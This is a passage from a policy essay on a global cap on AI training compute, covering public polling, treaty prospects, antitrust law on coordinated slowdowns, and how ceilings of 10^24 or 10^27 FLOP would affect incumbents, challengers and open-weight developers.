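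The heads of these companies have nevertheless asked for limits on their own speed, which critics in 2023 had little reason to expect. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but he insisted that pacing does not mean stopping, so his support does not extend to a hard ceiling.

Companies may be unable to block a ceiling that a government wants. American export controls have cost Nvidia sales in China since 2022. Goldstein recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing only undefined national security concerns. An administration that can do this to a leading company can also stop a training run. Wachter suggests measures one country could take alone, such as making AI companies answer for the risks of their technology and restricting their access to electricity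 and water.

For now, American leaders mostly agree with the companies that would oppose a ceiling. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) disagreed about self-regulation, arguing that the White House accord needed binding enforcement or federal oversight. Companies and investors can make a ceiling politically risky to support, but they cannot veto it.

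### What voters tell pollsters

The claim that the public does not care is the weakest of the four. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

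That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should never build it, or should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, so its wording deserves more suspicion than Gallup's.

Independent polls in 2026 also found public concern about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask* (2026) cites this figure and compares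 five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

None of these questions mentions a limit on training compute. Gallup asked whether people would accept slower development, but not whether they would accept higher prices, a smaller pension fund or foreign inspectors in American data centres. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a ceiling, a licence, better safety tests or fewer chatbots at work. Voters who worry about AI may also choose a candidate based on other issues, such as the cost of living.

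Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* covered 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. American voters may therefore push their government towards a ceiling sooner than people in Asia push theirs.

### Can pessimism defeat a treaty?

Some advocates reply that a treaty looks impossible mainly because influential people keep saying it is. The title of an AI Frontiers article presents politicians as what is missing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American story of an AI race with China may misrepresent China's priorities, and that it is damaging international cooperation.

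The reply is correct where each side would like to stop but doubts that the other will. If we treat the ranks in the first payoff table as amounts, a developer does better to stop whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop. A widely believed forecast of failure can convince developers that their rivals probably won't stop, so they keep going and the forecast comes true. But optimism about treaties will not change the choice of a government that would rather win than see both sides stop.

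Such a government might still change its mind about the danger. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States had to reach AGI before China. The Future of Life Institute answered that this makes sense only if somebody can win the race, and that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people. A president who came to believe this would have little reason to want to win. The advocates' best hope is therefore to persuade leaders that the technology is dangerous, which is different from persuading them that a treaty is possible. Leaders do change course. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with it in 1987.

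Other obstacles would remain even if everyone believed a global ceiling was achievable. Smuggled chips would stay hidden, training methods would keep improving, and engineers would still need years to build secure monitoring devices. Governments can shorten that delay by funding the work early. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, recommends that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share research. Pessimism can do lasting harm because a government that thinks a treaty is hopeless will not fund the equipment, and so will not have it ready if an accident suddenly makes a treaty popular.

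## The objection that a ceiling is anticompetitive

Some critics would oppose a ceiling even if governments could agree on one, because they expect it to protect the leading AI companies from competition. They suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that bind them, often to keep rivals out. The suspicion is reasonable, since the heads of several leading companies have asked for regulation. However, most of these critics were attacking licences or agreements between companies, which affect competition differently from a flat limit on training runs.

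### Bootleggers and cartels

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. A month later the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, attacked such ideas in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used an economists' parable about Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. He argued that in AI the Baptists were sincere campaigners and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel, protected from start-ups and open-source software.

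That October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. He singled out licensing as the policy to resist. Around the same time, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He feared a ban on open research that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was then a leading publisher of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

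None of the three was describing a hard cap. In a joint broadcast in April, Ng and LeCun had also opposed the six-month pause, but mainly because they thought it would obstruct useful research.

Licensing tends to favour large companies. If a licence costs $10 million in audits and legal work, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of that on it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends half. A cap, by contrast, costs a company almost nothing as long as its training runs stay well below the limit, and a rich company cannot pay to exceed the limit.

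Capture is still possible, because somebody has to choose the level and the starting date. A company that had just finished a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP would benefit from a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 that began the following month and let it keep its model. A company that is behind can also benefit from a pause. Musk signed the 2023 letter, which asked others to stop at GPT-4, within weeks of registering xAI in Nevada. But the groups that drafted hard caps, such as MIRI and PauseAI, sell no AI models, and Altman and Amodei, whom LeCun accused, have not asked for a hard cap.

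Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made the same charge against Amodei in 2025, when he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The charge grew much louder in September 2026, after he called for slower development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

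Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, went further in his Cohere essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which calls the leading companies "a cartel by any other name" for wanting to set both the safety standards and the speed of progress. Huamani and Chan reported that he objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest too.

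Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose credit ratings would count under its rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. By 2000 there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that only they could decide who was qualified to sell and service complex, safety-critical machines.

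Both examples are good reasons to be wary of licences and approved evaluators, since somebody has to decide who qualifies. They apply less to a published FLOP limit, which involves no such choice. Gomez was attacking an agreement among companies, and a person could accept his whole argument and still support a ceiling set by a legislature.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

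A joint pause could easily fall into the second group, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that good intentions would make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' association that had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient if the aim were to prevent a catastrophe that would hurt people far outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

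European law is at least as explicit, since the EU's founding treaties prohibit agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A worldwide pause among companies would therefore need permission in several jurisdictions.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models.

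| Version | What the companies commit to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract to stop when any member's model fails | High; possibly illegal per se |
| **Shared auditor** | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to stop | Significant, but easier to defend |
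| **Legal requirement** | Nothing to each other; the law tells them to stop | None |

The measures that would reassure rivals about a pause also make it easier to prosecute, because written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating all help prove that an agreement exists. A company that stops on its own is legally safe but has no assurance that the others will do the same. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks that keeping even this promise could amount to an illegal agreement.

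A ceiling set by statute, or by a treaty whose limits Congress has written into American law, avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. A request from the White House would give much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Aguirre's plan begins with the executive branch asking companies to stop, and the companies would be much safer answering separately than agreeing on a joint reply.

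Companies may also campaign together for a ceiling. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled on a case about railroads that had run a publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the trucking companies. It held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint attempts to persuade lawmakers, even when the aim is to hurt a rival. The exception is a sham campaign that uses the government process itself to harass a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore lobby together for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but they could not safely agree to observe it before Congress enacted it.

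### The quarrel over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the government to mediate and to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

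The two positions are closer than they sound, because companies can do a lot of safety work without agreeing to slow down. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman's reply is convincing for tests and incident reports, but much less so for a shared limit on the pace of development.

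On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. The suit alleges harm to paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. It contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

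Public support for somebody else's proposal is weak evidence of a binding deal, and Amodei had written that certain steps needed government help first. Lehane's remark may matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. Whatever the court decides, the suit will discourage executives from publicly saying they would slow down if their rivals did.

The Trump administration was hostile to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal competition agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the combination would create barriers to entry and protect incumbents. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

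*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the exemption request a ruse. The administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Competition lawyers mostly prefer measures short of a formal antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies that coordinate a slowdown need special protection. Most rejected a formal exemption, and many wanted the antitrust agencies to publish guidance or answer companies' questions quickly. One panellist recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Lawfare had already published a similar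 proposal by Felstead in March, under which the agencies would promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

Guidance of this kind would help with shared tests, but it would not protect an agreed ceiling from lawsuits, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal agencies say. Another of the Chamber's experts opposed any exemption and preferred that the government regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. This argument against a waiver is also an argument for legislation, which could set a ceiling.

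### Who would gain and who would lose

A lawful ceiling can still harm competition. The effects depend mostly on its level, which determines how much it costs to train a model at the ceiling. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 690,000 hours on one H100. If renting the chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $1.4 million, and a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. These figures exclude research, staff and failed experiments.

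At the lower ceiling, thousands of companies and universities could afford the largest legal training run, but it would be tiny compared with the runs used to train existing products. The higher ceiling is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so most developers could keep increasing the size of their runs for years if they could raise the money. The table assumes that companies may keep selling the models they have already trained, as MIRI's agreement allows.

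| | Ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners of large existing models** | Gain protection, because nobody may train a rival of the same size | Lose the chance to pull ahead by outspending others |
| **Challengers** | Can match any new model cheaply, but not the old ones | Can catch up, if they can raise the money |
| **Open-weight developers** | Cannot replace their best models with larger ones | Hardly affected |
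| **Chip makers** | Lose sales for large training runs | Lose little at first |
| **Poorer countries** | Can afford a run at the ceiling, but depend on foreign owners for the best models | Cannot afford such a run, but could buy from more suppliers |

Under the lower ceiling, owners of large models would also save the money they now spend on replacing them. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could keep earning revenue from existing models during a slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These benefits make restraint easier for companies to accept, but they also worry competition lawyers. The game described at the start includes payoffs only for the two developers, not for their customers, who might have preferred the race.

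For open-weight developers, licences are a greater threat than a high ceiling. ControlAI would require licence applicants to explain how they could shut their systems down, but a developer can't shut down a model once thousands of people have downloaded copies. Ng and LeCun were right to worry about such rules. Many companies have an interest in open models. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter supporting them, and the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Anthropic has said that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

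A ceiling would hurt chip makers less than it might seem, because developers use most of their chips for experiments and serving customers. Chip makers would lose far more under the rest of MIRI's agreement, which restricts better chip designs and allows limits on production. A ceiling might increase some sales, since developers who cannot train a larger model may use more computation on each answer. This would favour companies that own large data centres, so small companies would still be at a disadvantage to Google under a cap on training.

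Poorer countries have mixed interests in a ceiling. It would stop the gap in training budgets from growing, and more suppliers could lower prices. But poorer countries would wait longer for better medical or farming tools, even though they had little part in the AI race. They would also have little say over the rules under MIRI's agreement.

### A monopoly above the ceiling

The plans that exempt one joint laboratory would create a legal monopoly. The MAGIC proposal of 2023 would allow only its consortium to train models above 10^24 FLOP, and ControlAI's GUARD appears to have a similar privilege. A hospital that wanted a more capable model than the ceiling allows could buy it from only one supplier. If that supplier charged too much or sold a poor product, no competitor could legally train a rival model. The monopoly would also become more valuable whenever the laboratory improved its models,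 since everyone else would have to stay below the same ceiling.

One defence of a cap is that frontier AI tends towards monopoly anyway, so governments might as well control the monopoly. A model, like a railway, is expensive to build but cheap for each further use. A company with more users can also collect more data and build better models. Goldstein and Salib reject the claim that AI tends towards monopoly in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). If they are right, exempting one laboratory from the cap would remove competition that could otherwise have survived.

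Member states could limit the damage by selling access at cost, on published terms that are the same for every country. They would then have to resist using the laboratory for their own industries or armed forces. Limiting the laboratory to safety research, with no products to sell, would remove most of the commercial problem, but also much of the reward that MAGIC and GUARD offer countries for joining.

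### When old models stay on sale

Supporters of a uniform ceiling reply that it constrains the leaders first. At 10^27 FLOP this is largely true. A developer whose last run used as much compute as Grok 4's could only double the size of its runs, while one whose last run matched DeepSeek-V3's could grow them about 300-fold. If both increased their training compute fivefold a year, the first would reach the ceiling in about five months and the second in about three and a half years.

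At a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the reply to this objection fails if existing models above the ceiling stay on sale. The leaders would have to stop training such models, but they could keep selling ones that nobody else may reproduce. A challenger limited to the ceiling would need 5.7 years to match Grok 4 if training efficiency tripled each year, or about 18 months at MIRI's fastest estimate for catching up. MIRI's restrictions on research, which help keep the ceiling effective, would also protect the incumbents by lengthening that wait.

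Distillation from the old models could shorten it. But Willison says Anthropic wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and Aguirre's strict counting rule would include the old model's compute. Under a ceiling of 10^24, his rule would prohibit distilling any model above the ceiling. Under his own ceiling of 10^27, a developer could still distill Grok 4.

The AI Futures Project argues instead that a slowdown based on compute applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government cannot use it to punish one it dislikes. Officials could still take bribes to overlook a violation, but this would be easier to expose than a biased judgement about safety. The argument still holds if old models stay on sale, because it is about officials choosing favourites. However, it does not make the result fair, since a company's position would depend on what it had trained before the deadline. Exceptions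 weaken the argument, and MIRI's agreement lets officials approve some runs above the ceiling.

Open-weight models would somewhat limit the incumbents' power. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and any company can offer them to customers. An incumbent could therefore charge a high price only for abilities that the free models lack.

Governments could go further and withdraw every model above the ceiling, as Miotti's draft treaty would. That would end the owners' protection from competition, but people would lose tools they use every day. It would also be hard to enforce against downloaded copies, so companies that had kept their models private would suffer most. Less drastically, governments could tax sales of the old models or make their owners sell access to competitors on equal terms, as regulators have often required of telephone companies. MIRI's agreement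 contains no such rule.

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP could soon raise the same problem. If GPT-6 Astra took around 8 × 10^26 FLOP, as the rough estimate earlier suggests, a slightly larger run would exceed the ceiling. Companies would have a strong incentive to finish such runs before a new law took effect. Lawmakers could discourage this by applying the limit to every run still under way on the day they announce it.
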